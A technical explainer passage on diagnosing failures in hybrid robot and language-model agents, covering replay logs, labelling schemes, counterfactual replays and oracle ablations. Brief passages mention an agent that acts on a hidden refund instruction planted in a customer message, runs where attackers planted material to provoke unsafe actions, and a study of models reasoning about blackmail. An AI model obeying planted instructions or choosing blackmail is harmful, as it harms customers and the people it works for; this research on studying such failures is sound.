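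Unlike the original program, this sum has a gradient, so training can adjust each network's weights according to how much that network contributed to a wrong final answer. The method needed no labels for the intermediate steps. Training one question-answering network, BLIP, this way raised VisProg's accuracy from 51.0 to 54.7 percent on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and from 73.6 to 81.2 percent on NLVRv2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true.

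### Recording a run so that somebody can replay it

Record and replay relies on the fact that ordinary code usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs. During the run, a recorder saves everything that enters the program from outside, including camera images, readings from the arm, the time, random numbers and the outputs of the networks. Later, a developer can rerun the program on a laptop, without the robot or the networks, by feeding it the saved values. The program then takes the same branches in the same order. If it takes a different branch, something is missing from the record, so replay is also a good test of whether the log is complete.

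This is enough for studying what happened, but a developer who changes the program to see what would have happened may need a model answer that the record does not contain. The developer then has to call the model again, and it may behave differently than it did in the original run.

A model on a company's server sometimes gives different answers to the same question, even when the setting for random choice is at zero. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a score. The setting, called temperature, controls how randomly the system chooses among the candidates. At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring one, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

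The main obstacle is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores can therefore shift slightly depending on how busy the server is. This rarely matters when one candidate is far ahead, but it can reverse a gap like the one between "glass" and "wood". In a long answer, a changed token also becomes part of the input for every later token. A company may also update a model without changing its name, or move it to different hardware.

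Sardianos and colleagues propose saving a "determinism capsule" with each run. It holds the random seed and sampling settings, a hash of each model version (a short fingerprint that changes if the model does) and every response from an external tool. For a hybrid agent, it makes sense to add the program itself, the code that prepares images and the software library versions. One can keep a copy of an open model's weights, but for a hosted model the best available substitute is usually a dated version name and the complete request.

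When exact reproduction is impossible, they repeat the replay many times and report an interval, which is wide if there are few repeats. If `ask()` returns "yes" 20 times out of 20, the true rate of other answers could still be about 14 percent, because at that rate the chance of 20 straight "yes" answers is 0.86²⁰, or roughly 0.05.

A physical robot also needs a simulator to replay a changed motion, because nobody can put the coffee back exactly as it was. The simulator's full state must be saved during the run or rebuilt afterwards from the sensor data.

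### How much detail helps

A more detailed log is not always more useful to whoever has to read it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote a control program for a simulated robot, received a report on how its runs had gone, and revised the program. The researchers varied how finely the report divided a run. A per-episode report covered the run as a whole, a per-motion report gave the outcome of each movement, and a per-skill report gave the return values and state changes around each meaningful step, such as locating or grasping an object. The table gives success rates in percent on layouts that the agent had not practised on.

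| Task | No feedback (initial program) | Per episode | Per motion | Per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Hanging | 0 | 7 | 45 | 90 |
| Syringe Packing | 0 | 90 | 55 | 50 |
| Gear Meshing | 0 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| USB-C Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Cable Routing | 17 | 17 | 0 | 27 |
| Overall | 3 | 25 | 36 | 52 |

In Tool Hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench on a hook by its ring. With per-episode reports, the agent learned that the wrench had missed the hook and kept rewriting the final reach, but the error came from an earlier step that had misestimated the ring's position. Per-motion reports helped once the bad estimate had produced a bad movement, but they had no entry for the estimate itself because estimating a position is not a movement. Per-skill reports included that entry, and success rose to 90 percent.

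Syringe Packing fell instead, from 90 percent with per-episode reports to 50 percent with per-skill reports. Chen and colleagues explain that a syringe lying across the opening of the box already reveals the problem, so the agent doesn't need a detailed history. This explains why the per-episode reports were enough, but not why the per-skill reports did worse. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Some of the reference runs counted each episode as one trial instead of two, so packing only one of the two syringes earned no credit.

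The smaller differences are also weak evidence. In Gear Meshing and USB-C Insertion, a program usually solved every test layout or none, so the percentages mostly reflect how many programs worked. The gap between 70 and 80 percent in Gear Meshing is therefore no reason to prefer per-motion reports.

How the report expressed positions mattered too. Chen and colleagues gave agents the same scene state in different forms. Agents succeeded at Tool Hanging 25 percent of the time with coordinates measured from a fixed point in the room, and 63 percent with coordinates measured from the objects. Adding the positions of useful parts, such as the ring, raised success to 90 percent. The agents could in principle have calculated the object-based coordinates from the fixed-point ones, but they often failed to. A trace is therefore more useful if it also records quantities like the distance from the gripper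 to the ring, even when somebody could calculate them later.

How much a detailed report helps also depends on the model reading it. In a separate comparison, several models received the same kind of detailed report for two rounds of revision. Opus 5 rose from 45 to 74 percent and GPT-6 Astra from 43 to 48 percent. All of these figures measure how well an agent repaired its program, which is only indirect evidence that it found the right cause, because an agent can fix a program without understanding what was wrong or find the cause and still write a bad fix.

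### Labels from human reviewers

To find out which component fails most often, developers usually collect failed runs and label each one, by hand or by rule, as a failure of perception, program or execution.

Gupta and Kembhavi inspected about 100 of VisProg's visual rationales for each of its four tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the leading source of error and affected 16 percent of the samples. On NLVRv2, they estimated that a better question-answering network could improve performance by up to 24 percent.

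Researchers who later inspected GQA examples also blamed the networks. Wan, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *A Stepwise Distillation Learning Strategy for Non-differentiable Visual Programming Frameworks*, checked 100 random GQA examples and found that most of VisProg's errors came from its visual modules. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues inspected 100 examples from each of three benchmarks, with programs written by DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-3, and found that very few of the programs were wrong.

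The most likely explanation is that language models became better at writing programs, so the networks caused most of the remaining errors. The comparison is rough because the question-answering networks had also changed, and 16 errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 24 percent. Still, the change is a good reason not to reuse old figures for the share of failures caused by programs or networks, since those figures describe one program writer working with one set of networks.

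Some of VisProg's failures came from neither the program logic nor the neural networks. The 2025 inspection had a category for answers that meant the same as the correct one but did not match it word for word, which is a scoring problem. Gupta and Kembhavi also found failures that they could fix by rewording the user's instruction, such as changing "CEO of IBM" to "most recent CEO of IBM". With the same networks, rewording raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for naming objects in pictures from 63.7 to 75.7. A reviewer could have blamed the network that returned the wrong name, and a better network might have handled the original wording, but rewording the instruction was the easier fix.

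Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers agree with one another in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, a study of a robot that drives around a kitchen and handles objects. A language model plans the steps, and a vision-language-action model carries them out. The robot failed in 81 of 100 episodes. The reviewers labelled each failure by its earliest unresolved error. If the robot missed a grasp but recovered within three further attempts, they ignored the miss. If it never picked up the object, they attributed the failure to the grasp rather than to the later attempt to put the object down. They attributed 21 percent of the failures to planning, 26 percent to driving and positioning the base, and 53 percent to handling objects.

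Three reviewers independently labelled 30 of the failures and agreed unanimously on 26. Some agreement happens by chance, so Wang and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the other four cases were two-to-one splits, pairs of reviewers agreed 91.1 percent of the time. Chance would produce about 37.6 percent agreement with these labels, so κ = (0.911 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376), or about 0.86. With 11 finer labels, such as an unstable grasp or a badly angled base, the reviewers agreed on 24 of 30 cases and κ was 0.79. Most disagreements were between similar failures, such as placing an object wrongly and losing hold of it on the way.

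This is high agreement for such fiddly judgments. It shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the rule identifies the right cause. In the main study, the reviewers checked suggestions from a coding model that had diagnosed each run three times. If reviewers saw the same suggestions in the agreement test, their labels were not fully independent.

The robot's overall scores suggest that some failures may come from the transitions between steps. The action model succeeded on 80 percent of single tasks, and the long tasks averaged 4.55 steps. If the steps were independent, about 36 percent (0.8⁴·⁵⁵) of the long tasks should have succeeded. Only 19 percent did, even though the robot could retry. This calculation is rough because a single task is not quite the same as a step in a long task. The low success rate is consistent with a common failure that Wang and colleagues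 describe, in which the robot drove to the right counter but stopped where its arm could not do the next step.

### Labels from rules

A program can label failures if a simulator has recorded everything. Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built such a procedure for *RoboQuest*, a benchmark of ten kitchen tasks in which the robot must first find something out, such as which drawer holds an object or what is written underneath a mug. The main agents are multimodal models that choose one movement command at a time, with no written program, but the procedure could also work for hybrid agents.

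The simulator saves its state 20 times a second, along with the images that the model received. The researchers use the saved states to render a mask for each image, which marks the pixels that belong to each object. For every requirement that the robot failed to meet, they trace the events that led to the failure, ignoring errors that the robot later repaired. The first test that applies in an ordered list determines the label, so the same log always gets the same result. Typical tests are whether the robot opened the compartment, whether the object was visible in any image, and whether the object landed on the floor.

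The procedure uses four labels for failures. "Missing evidence" means the robot never looked, and "wrong decision" means it ignored what was in view or acted against it. "Execution failure" covers missed grasps and drops, and "side effect" covers damage the robot did while trying to do something else. An episode can have more than one label. For example, an episode with a missing object and a dropped one counts half towards "missing evidence" and half towards "execution failure".

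Liu and colleagues applied this to 1,254 failed episodes from three models. Depending on the model, missing evidence accounted for 43 to 46 percent of the failures, wrong decisions for 23 to 31 percent, execution failures for 18 to 21 percent, and side effects for 7 to 13 percent. Weighting the episodes differently changed no share by more than 7 percentage points.

They also compared scenes where everything was visible with scenes where some objects were out of view or covered. Errors from missing evidence rose from 0.62 per episode to 0.89 when objects were out of view and 0.94 when they were covered. Wrong decisions rose only from 1.24 to 1.32 and 1.28, respectively. This supports the labels better than agreement among reviewers would, because hiding objects, a known cause of missing evidence, mostly increased the errors labelled that way.

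In a hybrid agent, the rules would not distinguish a detector that missed an object from a program that ignored a correct detection. They count an object as seen if at least 150 of its pixels were visible and bright enough in one image. The images are 512 by 512 pixels, so a patch 13 pixels across is enough, and a model can easily receive such a patch without recognising the object. The rules would then call the failure a wrong decision, as they explicitly do for a misread label on a mug. With a full trace, checking whether the detector's output at that moment included the object could separate detector errors from program errors.

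### What a label leaves out

The label for the failed coffee run depends on the labelling rule. Under the earliest-unresolved-error rule, the failure belongs to the vision-language model, which returned "yes" for a full cup. Under RoboQuest's rules, it would probably be a wrong decision if the coffee was visible in the picture. Under the smallest-change rule of *Embodied Turing Machines*, it might count as poor code design, because one line making the arm carry every cup level would have prevented the spill. All three labels are defensible, and a table of percentages rarely shows how many entries would change under another rule.

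A failure can also originate outside the run. Chen and colleagues had agents write programs using exact object positions from the simulator, then adapt those programs to camera images. Over seven tasks, this two-stage training reached 52 percent success, compared with 46 percent for agents that used cameras from the start. The advantage depends on one task, Threading, where the success rates were 86 and 2 percent. On the other six tasks, the average was 47 percent with two-stage training and 54 percent without it.

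Switching to cameras partway through did harm on some tasks, including Kitchen, where the success rate was 33 percent, against 62 percent for agents that had used cameras from the start. The agents that switched had settled on a grasp that needed more precise positions than the cameras could supply, and agents in this experiment tended to patch their early programs instead of rethinking them. On average, a program contained 12.0 skills before the switch and 12.7 at the end. A reviewer who watched one failed Kitchen run would see a slightly wrong position followed by a missed grasp, and might well label it a perception failure. But agents that had worked with the same cameras from the start wrote programs that coped better, so it is more useful to say that the program needed too much precision. A reviewer would have to compare programs to find this, because a single trace shows only one of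 them.

A single label also hides joint causes. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), concerns robots that choose a grasp and then plan a movement with the object in hand. A poor grasp and a poor plan can end in the same collision. To tell them apart, the researchers fix the grasp, run the rest of the task K times with small random changes, and calculate

q = number of successes / K

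They blame a failed run on the planning if the robot usually succeeds with that grasp, and on the grasp if the robot usually fails with it and the object slips or drops. They have a separate label for holding the wrong part of an object, and they discard unclear cases or give them mixed labels. They then train a network to estimate the probability of each label from a single run.

The result might be 0.5 for the grasp and 0.5 for the planning, which is less misleading than a forced choice between them. Xu and colleagues use these numbers to decide how strongly to retrain each component, and they caution that the labels need not be mutually exclusive physical causes. But the numbers have to add up to 1, so an even split is ambiguous. The failure may have required both errors, or either alone may have been enough, and the two cases need different repairs. If the network cannot distinguish which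 component was responsible, someone has to run another test.

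## Replaying a run with one network's output replaced

The most direct test is to go back to a single call, replace the network's output with a different value, and let the program continue. If the coffee now stays in the cup, the original output was a cause of the spill. This test is a counterfactual replay, which applies the callee contrast to one recorded run.

### The procedure

1. Choose a call to test, such as `ask()` on line 5, and an outcome that a script can check, such as whether coffee landed on the table.
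2. Restore the program's variables, the robot and the scene to their state just before the call.
3. Skip the call and give the program the substitute instead.
4. Run the program forward, calling networks again wherever it reaches them, and record the outcome.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, because networks and physics both vary from run to run.
6. Do the same number of repeats with the original value put back in.
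7. Subtract one failure rate from the other, and report the difference with an interval.

For step 2, *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarts the whole system, uses record and replay up to the chosen point, and makes live calls from there on. The tool stops the replay if a request doesn't match the recorded one.

Step 6 is easy to leave out, but it is important. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied language-model agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. They took failed runs, restored each to a random step, replayed the agent's original action, and let the agent continue. The agent completed the task in 27.7 percent of the continuations, although nobody had corrected anything. They call this control a paired placebo and subtract its success rate from that of every proposed correction. They found no earlier replay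 method that reported such a control.

The lack of a control is a bigger problem when a test counts a step as responsible if any of several edits succeeds, as Bonagiri and colleagues' score does. If each continuation had a 27.7 percent chance of succeeding on its own, three edits with no effect would still produce at least one success 62 percent of the time (1 − 0.723³). Their results are less affected by chance because the outcomes came from deterministic re-execution or from a model's prediction. But the rule would be a poor choice for a robot whose networks' outputs vary from run to run.

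### Choosing the substitute

Suppose an investigator replaces the "yes" that `ask()` returned with each of several substitutes and replays the coffee run 20 times per substitute. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Value given to the program | Question it answers | Spills in 20 replays |
|---|---|---|
| The original "yes" (control) | Does the failure happen again? | 20 |
| The correct value, "no" | Would a correct answer have prevented the spill? | 0 |
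| A null value, here an empty string | What does the program do without an answer? | 0 |
| A fresh answer from the same model about the same picture | Would this model make the same mistake again? | 12 |
| Another model's answer about the same picture | Would a different model have prevented the spill? | 3 |
| The same model's answer about a different cup | Did the answer depend on this picture? | 10 |

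The effect of a null value depends on how the program handles it. Here it gives the same result as the correct value only because line 6 treats everything except "yes" as a no. If the programmer had written `if answer != "no"`, the empty string would have made the agent spill the coffee all 20 times.

Researchers who switch off parts of a language model to see what they do have the same problem. They often set a part's output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several alternatives, including the part's average output, its output for another input, and a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance least. Averages don't transfer well to hybrid agents, because "yes" and "no" have no average and the average position of two cups may be a place where there is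 no cup.

Replacing the network's output with an answer about a different cup keeps the format and the usual mix of answers, but the answer no longer depends on the picture of the right cup. In the example, this led to 10 spills, compared with 12 when the replacement was a fresh answer about the right cup. The picture of the full cup therefore seems to have had little effect on the answer, though a difference of two spills in 20 replays could easily be due to chance.

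The correct value can also carry more information than the callee could have returned. In Bonagiri and colleagues' experiments, the model that wrote the replacement steps could see the correct final answer, with instructions not to use it directly. Removing that answer from the prompt lowered results by 21 percentage points on a benchmark of hard web-search questions and by 6 on one of medical browsing. Some repairs may therefore have worked by passing the answer along rather than by correcting the step. Canale and Soulis guard against this by discarding the free-text reasons attached to a replacement action and shortening its other text. For `ask()`, the substitute should be just "no", without additions such as "it is full, so carry it level".

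### Why 60 percent and 0 percent do not conflict

Forcing the answer "no" lowers the spill rate from 100 percent to 0, but drawing a fresh answer lowers it only to 60. The first result seems to make `ask()` entirely responsible, and the second only partly. In fact they measure different things, and a little arithmetic connects them:

spill rate after resampling = P("yes") × P(spill | "yes") + P("no") × P(spill | "no") = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

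Resampling the answer lowers the spill rate by 40 points, which is the 0.4 probability that the answer changes times the 100-point effect of changing it. Forcing the answer to "no" measures only the 100-point effect. The program depended completely on the answer, and the model was unreliable about this picture.

Both facts help in choosing a repair. The model returns "yes" 60 percent of the time, so if its answers were independent, a program that asked three times and required three yeses would spill the coffee in about 22 percent of runs (0.6³). If the model had returned "yes" in all 20 samples, asking again would not help, though forcing "no" would still prevent every spill.

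A resampling effect of zero therefore does not rule out a network as the cause of a failure, because the network may be wrong every time. At temperature 0, a network that is wrong once will usually be wrong on every resample. For the same reason, resampling can never show that the program logic is at fault. Code with a badly chosen threshold does the same thing on every replay, so the investigator has to edit the threshold to see its effect.

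Twenty replays are enough to separate these two results because their Wilson confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval is 39 to 78 percent for 12 spills in 20 replays and 0 to 16 percent for no spills in 20.

### Total and direct effects

Replacing an early output also changes what later networks receive. Suppose the detector's box cut off the top of the cup, so the coffee was barely visible in the picture passed to `ask()`. The investigator replaces the box with a better one and runs the program forward, and the coffee spills in 2 of 20 replays.

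The better box explains only part of the fall in spills from 100 to 10 percent. Each replay also calls `ask()` again and gets a fresh answer, whichever box the program uses. With the original box put back in, the coffee spills in 12 of 20 replays, or 60 percent. So 40 points of the fall come from calling `ask()` again, and the other 50 come from the better box.

Those 50 points are the box's total effect, which includes everything that changes downstream. A direct effect leaves out whatever passes through some later variable, called the mediator. Here the mediator is the answer from `ask()`. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) sets out Judea Pearl's definitions of both. Write Y = 1 for a spill, b for the original box and b′ for the better one:

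total effect = E[Y | b′] − E[Y | b] = 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5

controlled direct effect = E[Y | b′, "yes"] − E[Y | b, "yes"] = 1 − 1 = 0

For the second line, the investigator holds the answer at "yes" in both sets of replays. The robot then grasps the full cup and spills the coffee whichever box is used, so the box has no direct effect. A direct effect was possible because the program also uses the box to set where the gripper closes.

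Pearl's natural indirect effect isolates the other path. The gripper uses the original box, but the program receives the answer the model would have given about the better picture. This also gives 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the whole effect of the box passed through the answer. A developer who knew only the total effect might have wasted time improving the gripper's aim.

In a robot, effects also pass through the physical scene. A crooked grasp brings the coffee closer to the rim and changes the camera images that the next controller receives. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) separates these two paths for groups of agents by splitting the total effect of an action into a part that passes through the agents' later decisions and a part that passes through the state of the environment. The split requires measuring the second part for the reverse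 change, from the new action back to the original one.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, turned this kind of test into open-source software. It is for agents in which a language model chooses every step, and the user supplies a function that scores the outcome of a run from 0 to 1. The software offers five interventions on a step:

- `do_resample` draws the model's action again.
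- `do_action` forces a particular action.
- `do_observation` replaces the result that a tool returned.
- `do_context` edits the history that the model sees.
- `do_policy` switches to a different model from that step onwards.

In a hybrid agent, the program corresponds to the model that chooses the steps, and the output of a network it calls corresponds to a tool's result. Most of the substitutes in the coffee example would therefore be uses of `do_observation`. The fresh answer corresponds to `do_resample`.

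Shah's main method resamples each step in turn, runs the agent forward many times, and compares the outcomes with the recorded run. This has the problem that came up with the detector's box. Resampling any early step re-rolls every later one, so a harmless step appears to matter if it comes before the one that does. For the coffee run, assuming that the detector finds the cups equally well every time, the results would be:

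| Call resampled | Spills in 20 | Change from the recorded run | Change from a control with the original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `detect()`, line 1 | 12 | −40 points | 0 |
| `ask()`, line 5 | 12 | −40 points | −40 points |
| `grasp()`, line 7 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| `place()`, line 8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The third column makes the detector look as important as the vision-language model. Shah addresses this with the point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose interval still excludes zero. After that step, trying again no longer rescues the run. Here the rule correctly selects `ask()`. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The rule selects the step at which the agent decided on the refund, not the next step, which carried it out.

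The last column uses a control instead of a rule and gives the same result. When two steps matter, the control has the advantage of showing an effect for both, while the rule picks out only the later one. Neither method would find anything wrong with `place()`, because that controller tilts the cup every time. Forcing a level motion would show that `place()` was also a cause.

Shah checked the software on two small artificial models with planted causes. In the first, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the rule identified it. In the second, the failure required errors at two steps, and the one-step method overcounted by giving each step nearly all of the blame. A separate method based on Shapley values correctly split the blame almost equally. These tests are a good check on the calculations, but they aren't evidence that the software finds the causes of real failures, where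 nobody knows the answer in advance. The demonstrations used mock tools, and Shah leaves real side effects out of scope.

### Attributions made without a replay

Most published explanations of agent failures come from a person or a model reading the record of a finished run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the record cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure.

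One example comes from a collection of runs in which attackers planted material to provoke unsafe actions. The material arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but that was also how it arrived in 84.6 percent of the tasks in the analysis. After adjusting for the type of attack and of unsafe behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference in risk between services and local files.

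A method can also match the labels by guessing. In benchmarks for failure attribution, the label is usually the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the run. On three sets of failures from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the rule matched the label 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time.

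Canale and Soulis cite this range as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general, but it comes from three sets in which most of the agents had given up. On the five other sets in the same comparison, which include other benchmarks, the best rule of this kind scored between 5 and 41 percent.

The high scores come from a labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif call a step decisive if it puts the goal out of reach. An agent that gives up never takes such a step, so they label the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. They replayed 596 failures to look for a truly decisive step and found one in only 66. On failures with a verified decisive step, the last-step rule did about as well as chance.

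The convention also made a competent language model judge appear inaccurate. On one set, the judge matched only 41 percent of the labels, but it matched 85 percent after Naagarajan and Streif told it how they labelled runs that ended with the agent giving up.

ReplayRCA does not use labels. A model reads a failed run, names one step, and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restore the run to that step, carry out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate minus the placebo's success rate. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, with an interval from 40 to 63. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

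Choosing the last step does poorly under this scoring. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene there, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. They also used agreement between models as a stand-in for a label, measuring how often each model chose the step that most of the others chose. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on that measure but eighth on actual repair.

In one failed run, two diagnoses that a reader might have called nearly the same led to very different results. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine of the models replaced that email, and after each replacement the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent failed all five times. With the original refund, it succeeded three times out of five.

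A repair can succeed without being at the origin of the failure, though. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can fix the failure. Similarly, replay would show that `ask()` and `place()` both caused the spill, but not which was at fault.

### Checking the restored state

A replay is evidence about the original run only if the restored state matches the original one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every replay study to report a replay certificate, which is the measured rate at which continuations from the restored state, with nothing edited, agree with the original run. They found no published method that reported one.

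A test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows why saving the visible state may not be enough. They restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Runs continued from copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that as well, every continuation matched the live run.

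The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only for success would have missed the problem. The test did not use a language model, so it does not show how often such differences change what a real agent does.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the record in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most mismatches were harmless differences in the text about login expiry times, and only four runs had different database contents.

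Two versions of a replay can have matching records and still differ in a way that matters later. In one run, both versions passed all the checks, but one had used 20 different login tokens and the other the same token throughout. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the current token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. This worked in the version with 20 tokens, but the app rejected the request in the other. In a robot, the hidden difference might be a motor that has warmed up or the last few images stored in a controller.

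### Where replay breaks

Physical actions are the most obvious obstacle to replaying a run. One remedy is to simulate only the part that changes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company studied moments when a human driver took over from its self-driving software. It used the real record of the car and the surrounding traffic up to the takeover, then simulated a few seconds in which the software stayed in control. A short simulation has less time to drift from reality. Agents that work on a computer can usually be given a copy of the database or a mock email service.

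Another remedy is to stop the replay before the robot moves. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, change the information that a language model receives at one step and compare only its next action, without executing anything further. In the coffee run, this would mean replacing the answer and checking whether the program reaches `grasp()`. This is quick and safe, but it can show only whether the robot would have left the cup alone, not whether a different motion would have kept the coffee in.

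A substitute can also create a situation the agent would never meet. If the investigator changes the status from `place()` to "failed" while the cup stands safely on the tray, the investigator learns little about real failures from the program's response. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the same problem with correcting an agent's history after its mistake has changed the world. They suggest either restarting from before the mistake or changing the history and the world together.

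Ordinary code handles an invented "no" exactly as it handles a real one, but a network called later in the run may not. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the written reasoning of language models deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or copied from other reasoning had little effect on the decision. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Handwritten sentences left the nearby reasoning unchanged 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for the model's own.

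The remedy is to sample the network repeatedly and use an output that has the desired value. `ask()` returned "no" in 8 of 20 fresh answers, so "no" is a realistic substitute. If it had never returned "no" for this picture, forcing that answer would still test the program, but the result would apply to a run with a better network. Macar and colleagues also found that an idea they removed often came back later in the reasoning. Similarly, if a program asks the same question twice, the second answer can undo the substitution.

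Finally, a changed run may soon differ greatly from the original. If the table-clearing program ran in a loop, a "no" would send the robot to the second cup, and every picture from then on would be new. The recorded outputs would no longer apply, and differences in the outcome could come from events unrelated to the coffee. Repeating the replays many times helps average these out. Using the same random numbers in both sets of replays can also help, although Shah notes that this is hard once a language model receives different text in each.

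*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) keeps the two runs close together by restarting the simulation only one reaction time before the failure, or ⌈ρ/Δt⌉ steps for a reaction time of ρ seconds and simulation steps of Δt seconds. This works well for checking whether a car could still have avoided a crash. In the spilled-coffee example, a window that short would include the tilt of the arm but not the wrong answer that led the robot to pick up the cup.

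## Replacing perception with ground truth across a test set

A replay shows what one output did in one run. A developer who has to choose between buying a better detector and rewriting the program needs to know how much perception matters over hundreds of runs. An oracle ablation is the usual test. The developer runs the same programs on the same tasks twice, once with the learned perception and once with an oracle, which is code that reads the true positions of objects from the simulator and returns them in the detector's format. The result is a difference between two success rates:

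oracle gap = success with the oracle − success with learned perception

Visual question answering has a formal version of this idea. *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues, 2020) turns each question into a logical formula and leaves everything visual to a separate "oracle", which estimates how likely an object is to have some property or relation. A golden oracle takes those facts from human annotations of the picture, so better vision cannot fix the wrong answers that remain. *RoboScript* (2024) was an early robotics platform to examine perception and generated code separately in this way.

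### What the gap measures

Suppose the table-clearing program runs on 100 tables. It succeeds on 60 with its detector and on 75 with an oracle, so the gap is 15 points. That is what perfect detection would gain for this program on these tables. It is tempting to add that perception caused 15 of the 40 failures, but this doesn't follow. The full results might look like this:

| Tables | With the detector | With the oracle |
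|---|---|---|
| 55 | Success | Success |
| 5 | Success | Failure |
| 20 | Failure | Success |
| 20 | Failure | Failure |

Suppose the detector also missed a full cup on 10 of the 20 tables in the last row, but `ask()` would have called that cup empty, so finding it would only lead to a spill. The detector then erred in 30 of the 40 failures (75 percent), correcting it rescues 20 of them (50 percent), and the gap is 15 (37.5 percent). One could defend either of the first two figures as "the share of failures due to perception", but not the third.

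The gap is smaller than the number of rescues because the oracle made the outcome worse on five tables. On those tables, the detector had missed a full cup, so the robot stayed away from it. This is a non-monotonic error, in which correcting one component makes the whole system worse.

Even the 20 rescued runs don't show that the detector was at fault, because a program that ran the detector twice might have rescued them too. If the controller dropped every cup, the gap would be zero however badly the detector performed, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the detector is any good.

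It helps to use the same tables in both conditions and report the rescues and the losses separately. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With two separate sets of 100 tables, the 95 percent interval around the 15-point gap is about ±13 points. With the same 100 tables, the variance of the gap is

(r + b − (r − b)²) / n = (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.0225) / 100

where r is the share of tables rescued and b the share lost, and the interval shrinks to about ±9 points. Some runs will change outcome by luck alone, so the developer needs a control here too, in the form of a second run with the detector.

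### Exact state and real cameras in CaP-X

Fu and colleagues built a comparison of this kind into CaP-X, where language models write programs for simulated robot arms. The core benchmark tests 12 models from around 2025 on seven tasks, which range from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. The benchmark is divided into tiers that set which functions and what feedback the model gets, and each task has 100 trials per tier.

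Tiers S1 and S2 offer the same high-level functions, such as one that returns an object's position and size. In S1, these functions use exact outlines and positions from the simulator. In S2, they work from colour and depth images, using perception networks such as SAM3, which outlines whatever matches a phrase. Tiers S3 and S4 replace the high-level functions with the smaller ones that engineers built them from. Average success across the models rose at every step from S4 up to S1, so exact state helped. Fu and colleagues treat S1 as an upper bound on reasoning.

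However, the step from S2 to S1 is not quite an oracle ablation as defined above, because the model writes a new program for every trial. Write S(P, perception) for the success rate of program P with a given kind of perception. There are then two gaps:

fixed program: S(P, oracle) − S(P, learned)

rewritten program: S(P′, oracle) − S(P, learned)

Here P′ is the program the model writes when it has the oracle. A developer deciding whether to upgrade the detector in a finished agent needs the fixed-program gap. CaP-X measures the rewritten-program gap, which is more about the model that writes the programs. The two gaps would be equal if the model wrote equivalent programs in both tiers. Response times faintly suggest that it didn't. Gemini 3 Pro took an average of 6.8 seconds to write a cube-stacking program in S1 and 9.6 seconds in S2, but these are averages over only 20 trials, and response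 times vary for many reasons.

S1 probably also removes more than vision. Fu and colleagues' software setup instructions list three servers for ordinary evaluations: SAM3, a network that proposes grasps, and a solver that calculates joint angles. Evaluations with exact state need only the solver. If S1 lacks the grasp network, the difference between the tiers covers both finding the cube and choosing how to hold it.

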